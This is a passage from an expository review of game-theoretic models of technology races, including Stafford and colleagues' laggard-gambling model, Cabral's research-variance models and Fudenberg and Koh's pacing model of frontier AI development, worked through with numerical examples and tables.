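High enmity alone does not make a laggard dangerous. It also needs a technology that could win. If version 1 becomes less effective while the disaster probabilities stay the same, the laggard needs a higher enmity to make gambling worthwhile. The formula above gives these switching points:

| Chance that version 1 ends the race | Laggard's chance of winning per attempt | Laggard gambles if enmity exceeds |
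|---|---|---|
| 14% | 3% | 0.77 |
| 13% | 2% | 0.83 |
| 12% | 1% | 0.91 |
| 11% | 0% | 1 (never) |

In the last row, the laggard's deployment could only cause a disaster, so no level of enmity below 1 would justify it. The paper's assumptions, together with its value for version 2, keep version 1's chance of ending the race below 15%, so a laggard with an enmity below about 0.71 would never gamble in this example. Stafford and colleagues find that, in general, enmity and low-tech performance can partly substitute for each other, but each has a minimum below which the laggard does not gamble.

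A race is fairly safe when the laggard gives up. With an enmity of 0.85, and ignoring progress in knowledge, the laggard stays out if version 1 has a 12% chance of ending the race. The only risk of disaster, about 8%, then comes from the leader's cautious deployments. If the chance is 14%, the laggard joins in and the risk rises to 43%. Better technology makes the race more dangerous here, even though each deployment is no more likely to cause a disaster.

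By this reasoning, in the paper's account of runners near the finish, an incapable laggard becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up and more cautious once it is level. The risk of disaster is then highest at a moderate gap.

The support for that picture is indirect. Before anyone masters the technology, the basic model has only one possible gap, between levels 2 and 1. A hopeless laggard and a capable one are both one level behind, and they differ in how well version 1 works. The model's states don't show that a racer further behind has less effective technology, though that is a reasonable interpretation. An extension without a perfectly safe level does allow gaps of two levels. There, the larger gap is the most dangerous state if enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and the safest if either is low, so the size of the gap matters less than whether the laggard's best technology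 could still win.

If a capable laggard is about to gamble, a third country could make the world safer by helping it catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. These policies are opposites, and either could backfire if the third country misjudges the laggard's capability. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as a general case for changing the gap. They suggest that it may be more effective to build institutions that reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying. A bargain like those Stafford and Trager study could also keep the laggard out of the race.

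Greater openness has mixed effects too. If states could no longer keep secrets from each other, two hostile rivals would be more likely to know the same things, and so to be careful. But openness could also turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one. And a state with a temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly, before its rival learned what it knows.

### Why the leader may deploy early

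A gambling laggard gives the leader a second reason to deploy, because the leader might prevent the laggard from doing harm as well as win. Suppose that the laggard deploys version 1 at its limit in every period and neither racer learns anything more. If the leader waits, the race ends in disaster with probability 0.11/0.14, or about 79%. If the leader also deploys version 1, the probability falls to 43%. The leader's deployments add some danger, but they often end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

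With a more effective version 2, the leader may go further and deploy at its own limit. Suppose that version 2 comes to nothing only 30% of the time instead of 75%. It then has a 59% chance of winning on each attempt, and still an 11% chance of causing a disaster. Ignoring progress again, the model's rules give the following risks of disaster:

| Leader's choice | Laggard stays out | Laggard gambles |
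|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (cautious) | 7% | 43% |
| Version 2 (at its limit) | 16% | 19% |

The leader prefers version 1 if the laggard stays out, because it will eventually win unless it causes a disaster, so it has no need to hurry. If the laggard gambles, the leader prefers version 2, which makes a disaster less likely and cuts the laggard's chance of winning from about 11% to 1%.

If both racers have an enmity of 0.7, the laggard stays out, the leader deploys cautiously and the risk is 7%. If their enmity is 0.9, the laggard gambles whichever version the leader uses, so the leader chooses version 2 and the risk is 19%. The leader would have been careful if the laggard had stayed out, but about three quarters of the 19% comes from its deployments, so an observer who looked only at the source of the risk might blame the leader.

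In this second example, catching up would not help much. Version 2 is so effective that level racers would deploy it as well, and the risk in a tie would be 16%. In a related special case in the paper, racers deploy at their limits throughout the race, and a tie is still safer than a gap when enmity and low-tech performance are high enough.

Stafford and colleagues compare the leader's motive to a state's reasons for a preventive attack. A state may start a war because it expects its rival to grow stronger and cannot rely on the rival's promises. The leader in a technology race similarly considers what will happen if the laggard catches up. Waiting gives the leader a chance to reach level 3 and win safely, but it also gives the laggard time to draw level. The leader is more willing to wait if it expects careful behavior in a tie, because it then has less to fear from one. If it expects reckless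 behavior, it has more reason to deploy sooner.

The argument depends on the model's assumption that the race stops when one state wins, after which the loser can no longer cause a disaster. This is plausible if the winner gains enough power to stop its rival's project. If the loser could go on deploying technology it did not understand, rushing to victory would protect the leader much less.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader keeps the laggard from winning, so the laggard's carelessness does no damage. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a leader at level 2 cannot shut the laggard out, because any attempt might fail and leave the laggard free to try. The laggard's willingness to take risks therefore affects the overall probability of disaster.

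### When safer technology raises the risk

The draft's other main result concerns risk compensation, people's tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. If deploying at the limit becomes less dangerous, a racer that would have waited or used a cautious version may deploy its most capable version instead.

One of the paper's charts shows a race that starts with a gap and an enmity of 0.3. Version 1 ends the race half the time and version 2 ends it 95% of the time. If deployment at the limit has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster, both racers wait, and they deploy cautiously if they draw level. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys cautiously and the laggard waits, and both deploy at their limits only if they tie. Below about 17%, both deploy at their limits from the start.

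In this model, a safety advance that reduced the danger of each such deployment from 18% to 16% would raise the overall risk of disaster from about 9% to about 17%. The danger per deployment would have to fall below about 9% before the overall risk returned to its original level.

This problem is worst between racers with low enmity, because they have more caution to lose. When enmity is high, racers may already be deploying their most dangerous versions, in which case any safety improvement reduces the overall risk. The paper suggests that in some situations researchers should share their results only once these are good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safe so that states will choose it over a more capable one. It does not conclude that safety research is harmful.

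By contrast, reducing enmity never raises the overall risk in the model's safest equilibrium, whatever the values of the other parameters.

### Variations on the model

The basic model assumes that a disaster harms both racers. In many real cases, the main victim is the state that took the risk. Stafford and colleagues give the example of the American military's rapid move from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. They find that their two propositions still hold when a disaster harms only the racer that caused it. A leader no longer needs to pre-empt a reckless laggard to protect itself, but both racers still have a reason to cut corners, because using a more capable version still makes them more likely to win.

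Another extension removes the perfectly safe third level. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is then as dangerous at level 3 as at the lower levels, although more likely to succeed. This weakens the case for waiting, since no amount of research guarantees victory. The results are largely similar, and making the technology more dangerous still raises the overall risk at first and then lowers it.

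The third extension adds more racers. With three, when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, the safest state has one leader and two laggards, because the laggards stay out. When both are high, the safest state is a three-way tie. In between, it can be two leaders and one laggard. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an additional close competitor always increased risk on average. Here, the effect depends on whether that competitor would otherwise have been a capable laggard. The authors nevertheless suspect that in a very open world more racers would mean more risk. Two level rivals may hold back because each has a good chance of reaching the safe technology first, and that chance shrinks as more competitors join.

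### What the authors leave open

Knowledge in the model comes in whole levels, so the results compare a tie with a one-level gap and cannot show how risk changes as a gap narrows gradually. Stafford and colleagues expect caution to increase as the gap shrinks, not only when racers are exactly tied, but the basic model does not show where the change would happen.

Research also proceeds at a fixed speed and costs nothing, which rules out the discouragement effect in Vickers's patent races. A laggard here can give up only by not deploying, and it keeps learning at the same rate as the leader. If research were expensive, a state might deploy early just to stop paying for the race. The authors think this would be rare, because states usually prefer to invest in other technologies or sources of power before the costs become unsustainable.

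A third assumption is that any racer that deploys may win, however far behind it is, and that no lead is large enough to end the race by itself. If a race instead ended when one side got far enough ahead for the other to give up, the paper suggests that the pattern would be closer to Hörner's perpetual race. Effort and corner-cutting would probably be greatest around the point where the laggard was about to give up, because a small gain there could decide whether the race continued. The paper leaves that model to future work.

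The draft's case for these mechanisms is theoretical. Its historical examples show that states sometimes accept shared dangers for an advantage, but not whether capable laggards take more risks than evenly matched rivals.

The racers also do not choose what kind of research to do, so the laggard can take risks with the technology it deploys but not with how it tries to catch up.

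## Choosing a long shot: who prefers the riskier research path

A laggard can keep improving the method everyone else uses or bet on an unproven one. Long-shot research paths have high variance, meaning their possible results are widely spread.

Long shots and careless deployments are risky in different senses. A long shot makes a racer's own progress more variable, and if it fails, the racer may lose only time. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard that deploys too early risks a disaster that would also harm its rival. Either kind of risk can exist without the other. A company could spend a year on an algorithm that turns out to be useless without endangering anyone, while another could release a system that is dangerous because it works exactly as planned. The two kinds go together only if long shots are also more hazardous, perhaps because racers understand new methods less well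 than familiar ones.

### When variance is worth having

Let *v*(*x*) be the value to a racer of being *x* steps ahead, where *x* is negative for a laggard. The value might be its chance of winning or its expected profit. A gamble that moves the racer *g* steps forward or back with equal odds is worth taking if

½*v*(*x* + *g*) + ½*v*(*x* − *g*) > *v*(*x*).

The gamble leaves the racer's position unchanged on average, so whether it helps the racer depends on the curvature of *v*. Suppose a racer's chance of winning is 0.1 when it is two steps behind, 0.2 when one step behind, 0.5 when level, 0.8 when one step ahead and 0.9 when two steps ahead. A leader one step ahead that gambles one step either way ends up with a chance of 0.9 or 0.5, and the average of 0.7 is worse than its current 0.8. A laggard one step behind that takes the same gamble ends up with 0.5 or 0.1, and the average of 0.3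 is better than its current 0.2.

The curve of *v* flattens as the leader pulls further ahead (it is concave) and steepens as the laggard catches up (it is convex). Variance therefore hurts the leader and helps the laggard.

In several models, the laggard takes the long shot. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, two firms compete through two stages of innovation, and the laggard is more likely than the leader to choose the riskier of two paths that take the same effort on average. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, studies a race that never ends, in which firms choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. He gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the safe one and the laggard the risky one.

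In *Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007), two players continuously make choices that jointly affect the variance, but not the average movement, of a single number measuring who is ahead. Each player's earnings at any moment depend on that number. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is far ahead, so a leader with a small lead may also take risks.

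### Why a leader copies and a laggard differs

*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows where the curvature can come from. In its model, two firms with fixed research budgets each choose between two research paths in every period. A firm that succeeds moves up one step. If both firms choose the same path, they either both succeed or both fail, like two laboratories testing the same ceramic as a superconductor. If they choose different paths, their outcomes are independent.

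Each firm earns a payoff *p*(*s*) in every period, where *s* is its lead. The two payoffs always add up to 1, and beyond a certain lead the leader gets all of it. Let *v*(*s*) be a firm's average payoff over the whole future, with later periods counting for less according to a discount factor δ. When the two paths are equally promising, the gap is as likely to widen by one step as to narrow by one. If φ is the chance of each, the definition of *v* can be rearranged as

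*v*(*s*) − ½[*v*(*s* − 1) + *v*(*s* + 1)] = [(1 − δ)/(2δφ)] × [*p*(*s*) − *v*(*s*)].

The left side is what a firm would lose by trading its current lead for an even chance of one step more or one step less. It is positive whenever the firm earns more now than it can expect to earn in the future. A leader that already takes the whole payoff is in that position because its rival may catch up, so it dislikes variance. A laggard that earns nothing now can only earn more later, so it likes variance.

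The variance that matters is in the gap between the firms, which cannot change while both follow the same path. A path is therefore a long shot only if the other firm takes a different one. The leader wants to take the same path as the laggard, and the laggard wants to take a different one. If the paths are equally promising, each firm chooses each path half the time. If one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. The laggard gives up some chance of success to be different, and the leader's expected lead grows. If one path is much better, both firms take it.

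The result holds when the leader is far enough ahead. For smaller leads, Cabral notes that the gap can shrink on average if firms care almost entirely about current payoffs and the payoff function is convex. In that case, each extra step is worth more to the leader than the last, and the leader, rather than the follower, prefers the riskier path.

### One round left

Suppose a race has one round left. Each racer either stays put or gambles, and a gamble moves the racer two steps forward or two steps back with equal probability. The racers choose simultaneously, and the outcomes of their gambles are independent. Whoever is ahead at the end wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The table gives the leader's chance of winning.

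| Lead | Both stay put | Only the laggard gambles | Only the leader gambles | Both gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

At a tie, gambling never changes anyone's chances, so any small cost of gambling keeps both racers safe.

At a lead of 1, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If both stay put, the laggard is certain to lose, so it should gamble. The leader should then gamble too. If the laggard's gamble fails, the leader wins whether or not its own succeeds, and if the laggard's gamble succeeds, the leader can win only by succeeding too. But once the leader gambles, the laggard does better by staying put. It then wins if the leader fails, which raises its chance of winning from 1/4 to 1/2. The leader then does better by staying put again.

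Each racer therefore has to be unpredictable. If the laggard gambles with probability *q*, the leader's chance of winning is

(1 − *q*) + ½*q* = 1 − ½*q* if it stays put, and

½(1 − *q*) + ¾*q* = ½ + ¼*q* if it gambles.

The leader is willing to randomize only if these are equal, which requires ¾*q* = ½, or *q* = 2/3. If the leader gambles with probability *p*, the laggard's chance of winning is

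½*p* if it stays put, and

½(1 − *p*) + ¼*p* = ½ − ¼*p* if it gambles,

so *p* is 2/3 as well. The leader wins two thirds of the time.

At a lead of 2, the race follows the familiar pattern in which the laggard gambles and the leader stays put. The leader would gain nothing by gambling, but the laggard gets an overall 1/4 chance of winning, because a success ties the race. At a lead of 3, the laggard cannot catch a leader that stays put. The leader is therefore certain to win, and any small cost of gambling deters the laggard.

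Now suppose that each gamble has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and hold the racers' choices fixed. At a tie the risk is zero. At a lead of 1, each racer gambles two thirds of the time, so the risk is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 2/3)² ≈ 6.6%.

The risk is 5% at a lead of 2 and zero at a lead of 3. It is highest at a small lead and zero both when the racers are level and when one is far ahead.

Racers that feared the disaster would choose slightly differently. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning is worth 1, losing 1 − *e* (where *e* is enmity) and a disaster 0. With these payoffs, a laggard one step behind a leader that stays put gets 1 − *e* by staying put and 0.95(1 − ½*e*) by gambling, so it gambles only if its enmity is above about 0.1. The leader also starts to gamble when enmity exceeds about 0.19. At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard gambles 79% of the time and the leader 59%, and the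 risk is 6.8%, almost the same as before.

The assumption about which path is dangerous matters much more. If staying put meant scaling up a familiar but hazardous technology, and the gamble were a harmless line of research, the 5% would apply to each racer that stayed put. The same choices would then produce a risk of 9.8% at a tie and at a lead of 3, but 3.3% at a lead of 1.

### The size of a breakthrough

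In the one-round example, the lead matters only relative to the size of the possible breakthrough. Both racers gamble some of the time if the lead is smaller than the breakthrough, only the laggard gambles if the two are equal, and nobody gambles if the lead is larger. If a breakthrough moved a racer four steps instead of two, the risk at a lead of 3 would be 6.6% instead of zero.

Even a small lead is therefore secure when the possible breakthrough is very small. This agrees with Fudenberg and colleagues, who found that a tiny head start can end a race when the laggard cannot leapfrog the leader.

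*Hail Mary Pass* (2023) models a race in which the leader wins the prize at a random moment, the follower can drop out for good, and either can try a risky move. A follower that is not far behind stays in, hoping that the risky move will let it catch up. As the variance of that move shrinks towards zero, the race approaches one in which the smallest head start decides the winner.

*Hail Mary Pass* also lets a risky move change a racer's average progress, whereas players in Anderson and Cabral's model can affect only the variance. If the risky move has a high enough average return, both racers take it. A company's choice of a risky path is then weak evidence of whether it is ahead or behind.

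### The shape of the gamble and the number of rivals

The result that the leader gambles at a lead of 1 depends on the gamble being all-or-nothing. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, assume instead that small gains and losses are more likely than large ones. In their model, fund managers compete for the best return over two periods, and only the winner gets a prize. Each manager chooses how widely its returns vary, up to a limit, without changing their average. With two managers, the one ahead in the last period takes no risk, however small its lead, and the one behind takes as much as it can.

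The one-round example gives the same result if a gamble can also have no effect. Suppose it moves a racer two steps forward with probability 1/4, two steps back with probability 1/4, and otherwise leaves it where it was. At a lead of 1, a leader facing a gambling laggard wins with probability 3/4 if it stays put and 11/16 if it gambles. So only the laggard gambles, and the risk of disaster is 5%.

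A leader that would play safe against one rival may gamble against several, because at least one of them is more likely to get lucky. In Chen and colleagues' model with three or more managers, the leader plays safe only if its lead is large enough compared with the best result its rivals are likely to achieve, and the lead it needs grows with the number of rivals. Suppose that in the example each laggard is one step behind. The leader stays put against one or two laggards. Against three, it wins 42% of the time by staying put and 46% by gambling, so all four racers gamble. The risk of disaster is 5% with one laggard, 9.8% with two and 18.5% with three.

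With three racers, a tie is no longer safe either. An all-or-nothing gamble leaves two level racers with the same even chance of winning, but among three, a racer that gambles alone wins half the time instead of a third, which gives the others a reason to gamble too. If all three gamble, the risk is 14.3%. Chen and colleagues find the same at the start of their tournament, where three or more equally able managers all take as much risk as they can. With only two, any amount of risk at the start is an equilibrium.

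Racers usually choose the most or least variable research path, but there are exceptions. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* finds that a contestant should maximize variability from a weak position and minimize it from a strong one, but that an intermediate level is sometimes best.

### How much time is left

With more time, a laggard can try more than once, so a leader needs a bigger lead to be safe. The next table returns to two racers and the all-or-nothing gamble and gives the total risk of disaster, again assuming the danger doesn't change what the racers do.

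| Lead | One round left | Two rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

A laggard that is three steps behind cannot win if only one round is left. If two rounds are left, a successful gamble now would put it one step behind in the last round, which it would win a third of the time. Its overall chance of winning is then 1/6, so it gambles.

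A laggard one step behind gains nothing by gambling before the last round. If it waits, its chance of winning is 1/3. If it gambles now, it is equally likely to end up one step ahead, where it would win 2/3 of the time, or three steps behind, where it would lose. Its chance of winning is still 1/3, so a small penalty for gambling is enough to make it wait. The riskiest lead is therefore 1 when one round is left and 3 when two are left.

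### Shared luck, and a leader that gambles more

The calculations so far assume that each racer's luck is independent. Two racers that bet on the same unproven method may succeed or fail together, as in Cabral's example of the superconductor. At a lead of 1 in the last round, if both take the all-or-nothing gamble, the gap stays the same and the leader wins. The leader's chance of winning is then 1 if the racers make the same choice and 1/2 if they make different ones. Each gambles half the time, and the leader wins 3/4 of races, compared with 2/3 when luck is independent. If each gamble still has its own 5% chance of causing a disaster, the risk of a disaster falls from 6.6% to 4.9%.

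A laggard prefers risks that the leader cannot copy. Chen and colleagues find that trailing managers take only risks specific to their own funds, because a leader could match any bet on the whole market and protect its lead. Basak and Makarov (2011), in *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management*, find that two risk-averse managers gamble in opposite directions when their performances are close.

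In *Risk-taking behavior in mutual fund tournaments*, Taylor (2003) considers two managers who each choose between a risky and a riskless investment. The manager who is ahead takes more market risk, contrary to the usual conclusion that the one behind gambles more. Hallahan and Faff, in *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds*, attribute the difference to the target the managers are trying to beat. The losing manager gambles if the target is fixed from outside, while the winning manager gambles if it depends on what the managers themselves do.

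The one-round example shows how this can happen when the gamble is better than fair. Suppose the racers share their luck and the gamble succeeds with probability *h*, which is more than 1/2. The leader's chance of winning is 1 if both racers make the same choice, 1 − *h* if only the laggard gambles and *h* if only the leader does. If the laggard gambles with probability *q*, the leader is indifferent when

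1 − *hq* = *h*(1 − *q*) + *q*,

which gives *q* = 1 − *h*. The same method gives *h* as the leader's own probability of gambling. With *h* = 0.6, the leader gambles 60% of the time and the laggard only 40%. The laggard holds back because the leader is likely to be on the attractive path already, and a laggard on the same path cannot catch up.

This reversal also occurs when luck is independent. With *h* still at 0.6, the leader gambles 79% of the time and the laggard 53%. The reversal depends on the gamble being all-or-nothing and the lead being smaller than the possible breakthrough. A leader three steps ahead with one round left has no reason to gamble, however good the odds, because it is already certain to win.

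Finally, the results depend on whether the racers can see each other's choices. In the earlier example of a fair gamble with independent luck at a lead of 1, if the leader sees the laggard's choice before choosing, the laggard gambles and the leader responds by gambling too. The leader then wins 3/4 of the time, and the risk of disaster rises to 9.8%. If the laggard moves second instead, a small payoff penalty for gambling is enough to keep the leader from gambling. The laggard then gambles alone, the leader's chance of winning falls to 1/2, and the risk is 5%. Cabral conjectures that seeing the rival's choice first would similarly help either racer in his model.

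## Why a leader may take more risk as its lead grows

In most of the models so far, a lead matters only because it helps a racer win. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a lead also earns money during the race, so a leader that slows down gives up income. They work out when this loss is large enough to keep a leader racing despite the danger.

### A safety threshold that moves

Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. Progress involves no luck and both firms have the same top speed, so a laggard can catch up only if the leader slows down.

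The safety threshold is the highest capability level at which current safety knowledge prevents disaster. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, whatever the firms do. Pacing means advancing no faster than the threshold, so a firm at the threshold paces by developing at speed *g*.

The danger depends only on the frontier, the capability of the more advanced firm. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year, this adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of a disaster is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%.

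Gan uses "state hazard" for the danger of having a model in use and "step hazard" for the danger of training a new, stronger one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all the danger is state hazard, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up, because its existing system is still too advanced. A laggard adds no danger, however fast it moves.

A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α is greater than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, an extra 0.1 of capability raises a firm's profit by about 22%, and the same advance by its rival lowers it by about 10%. If both advance by 0.1, both earn about 11% more. The firms care only about profit, development costs them nothing, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms also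 considered the harm to society.

### Three levels of danger

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the threshold and then keep pace with it as it rises. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses its most profitable speed given that the other firm is racing.

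Suppose the firms are level and on the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5. They discount future profits at a rate *r* of 3, and the hazard is 0.9 anywhere above the threshold. If they pace together, their profits grow at a rate of *g*(α − β) = 0.5. The future is then worth

*P* = 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.400

per unit of current profit. If they race together, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard works like extra discounting, so the future is worth

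*R* = 1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 = 0.345.

Both firms would therefore rather pace.

In general, the hazard may rise with distance above the threshold. In that case, the paper uses the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The paper's main theorem divides the possibilities into three regions.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
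|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and level firms on the threshold never pace for good |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is below this cutoff, either firm can do better by racing forever than by pacing, whatever its rival does. The upper cutoff is the extra profit growth a firm gets by racing while its rival's path stays the same. When the hazard is above this cutoff, a leader on the threshold gains by pacing for a while, even if its rival will never slow down.

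Between the cutoffs, each firm wants to race if it expects the other to race, although both would earn more if they both paced. Faster safety progress and a higher hazard both make pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain. Greater patience has the same effect if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the larger dangers later in the race.

### The lead at which slowing stops paying

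Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold and the other is a distance *G* behind. If the leader paces, the laggard closes the gap at speed 1 − *g* and catches up after time *G*/(1 − *g*).

In the example, the leader's profit does not grow during this time, because the laggard's progress cancels out the gains from its own. Once the firms are level, they pace together and profits grow at 0.5. If the leader races instead, it keeps its lead and its profit grows at 0.1, which is 1 less 0.9 for the danger. By slowing down, the leader therefore gives up growth of 0.1 now to get growth of 0.5 later, and it has to wait longer if its lead is larger.

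In the proof of their theorem, Fudenberg and Koh give a formula for what the leader earns by pacing until the laggard catches up, per unit of its current profit:

*C*(*G*) = 1/*m* + (*P* − 1/*m*) × exp(−*mG*/(1 − *g*)), where *m* = *r* + β − *g*α.

This equals *P* at *G* = 0 and falls as the lead grows, towards 1/*m*, the value of pacing against a laggard that never arrives. The value of racing stays at *R*, because the lead does not change while both firms race. In the example, *m* = 3.

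| Lead | Leader's profit as a multiple of the laggard's | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Paces |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Paces |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.353 | 0.345 | Paces |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.344 | 0.345 | Races |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 | Races |
| 1 | 20 | 0.333 | 0.345 | Races |

The two options are equally good at a lead of about 0.29, where the leader earns about 2.4 times as much as the laggard. Fudenberg and Koh do not report this break-even lead or the table, which are both calculated from the paper's formula.

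The difference between the options is small at every lead in the table except the smallest ones, but the choice between them greatly affects safety. With a lead of 0.28, the leader never goes above the threshold and there is no danger, whereas with a lead of 0.30, both firms race forever. The probability of a disaster is then about 59% within one unit of time, and a disaster is certain in the long run.

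Fudenberg and Koh prove more generally that when firms follow the pacing strategy, widening the gap never makes a racing leader pause. The size of the lead does not always affect this choice, though. The next table shows how the break-even lead varies with the hazard when the rest of the example stays the same.

| Hazard above the threshold | Leader on the threshold paces if its lead is below |
|---|---|
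| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 1 or more | Any lead |

If the danger is mild, the firms race even when they are level. If it is severe, a leader on the threshold paces no matter how far ahead it is. The size of the lead determines whether the leader races or paces only when the danger is between these extremes.

The break-even lead is also larger when safety progress is faster. With a hazard of 0.9, it is 0.08 if the threshold rises at a speed of 0.3, and 0.15 at a speed of 0.4. At 0.55 or above, the leader paces with any lead. More patient firms have a larger break-even lead too. It is 0.46 if the firms discount the future at a rate of 2 instead of 3, and 0.21 at a rate of 4.

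For pacing to be worthwhile, the leader must also expect the laggard to pace once they are level. With a lead of 0.1, the leader gets 0.370 by pacing if the laggard will do so. If the laggard would keep racing, the leader gets only 0.340 by pacing until they are level and then racing, which is less than the 0.345 it gets by racing immediately. Fudenberg and Koh use this case to show why a firm may refuse to slow down even though both firms would gain if both did.

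The laggard's speed makes this race safer because it shortens the time the leader has to wait, which makes slowing down more attractive. In the example, a third party that helped the laggard narrow the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 would make the leader switch from racing to pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same help would increase the risk.

### Why the lead has the opposite effect

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader needs only enough lead to stay ahead of its rival, so it can use the rest to take precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has no lead to spare, because every part of it produces income and the race has no finish after which the leader can ignore its rival. The laggard keeps advancing, so a leader that slows down loses both its lead and the extra profit.

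Slowing down also works differently in the two models. Armstrong and colleagues' teams make their own AI safer by taking more care, whereas a firm that slows down in Fudenberg and Koh's model only gives outside safety research time to catch up. The leader cannot use its profits to speed up that research, because *g* is the same whatever the firms do. If it could, it might still pace at leads where it races in the example. Anthropic and other developers do fund their own safety research, so a fixed *g* probably overstates how much a large lead encourages racing.

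Two other assumptions also push the leader toward more risk. The first is that each extra unit of capability raises profit by the same percentage however far ahead the leader is, which is doubtful for a company that already has most of the customers. The second is that a laggard that races always gains on a leader that slows down. In many of the patent races, the laggard would instead fall further behind or give up, so the leader could slow down without losing much.

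### When safety is behind the frontier

The analysis so far assumes that the leader starts on the threshold. If the frontier is already above it, pausing is less attractive because the firm loses growth while it waits for safety to catch up, and the danger continues in the meantime. A smaller lead is therefore enough to make the leader unwilling to wait. With the example's numbers, the same part of the proof implies that this lead falls quickly as the frontier starts further above the threshold.

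| Frontier's distance above the threshold | Leader pauses if its lead is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 (it paces) |
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 0.06 | 0.004 |
| More than 0.062 | It never pauses |

When the frontier is more than 0.062 above the threshold, even firms with equal capabilities race forever. Safety would take only about an eighth of a unit of time to cover that distance, but the expected loss from waiting is already too large. An industry well past the point of safety therefore has less reason to stop than one that has just reached it.

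In this situation, a larger lead makes the leader take more risk even when the hazard is severe. At a hazard of 1.2, for example, a leader on the threshold would pace with any lead. Level firms would pause at distances of up to about 0.09 above the threshold, but a leader with an extremely large lead would pause only up to about 0.015 above it.

If the hazard rises with the frontier's distance from safety, a leader above the threshold may race for a short time and then pause. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is proportional to this distance and safety advances at 0.9 of the firms' top speed. The leader first races, which keeps its lead the same and takes the frontier a little further from safety, and then pauses. The laggard catches up with the leader before the threshold does. Both firms then wait for the threshold to reach them, and after that they pace together.

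The leader gains by racing first because safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Each unit of time spent racing adds only 0.1 to the distance above the threshold, and the leader keeps its extra profit for longer. Eventually the hazard becomes high enough that the leader stops racing. If the hazard is the same at every distance, the leader never gains by delaying the slowdown, so it either slows down at once or races forever.

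### A leader that stops sooner

A different model by the same economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives the opposite result. Two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop. Stopping is permanent, and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Only pushing the frontier forward creates danger, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning profits with no further risk.

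A firm whose rival has already stopped should continue as long as its profit is growing faster than the hazard rate. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's market share depends on how far ahead it is, and the market grows with the firm's own technology. With one set of values from the paper's charts, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profit at a rate of 0.8 by continuing. It should stop when the hazard reaches 0.8, which happens after 3.47 units of time. If its rival had stopped at the beginning, the firm would stop after about 1.91 units. By then it would have about 87% of the market and little left to gain by getting further ahead.

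The probability of a disaster is about 44% if development ends at 1.91 and 78% if it ends at 3.47. Both probabilities and the 1.91 are calculated from the paper's formulas. When the firms see each other's decisions, development can end no later than 3.47, and in this example there is an equilibrium in which both firms stop then.

Two differences from the pacing model explain the reversal. A rival that has stopped cannot start again, so the leader can stop without losing its lead, and the gain from extending the lead shrinks as the leader takes over the market. If profits had the same form as in the pacing model, the size of the lead would not affect when the last firm stopped, because continuing would bring the same proportional gain at any gap.

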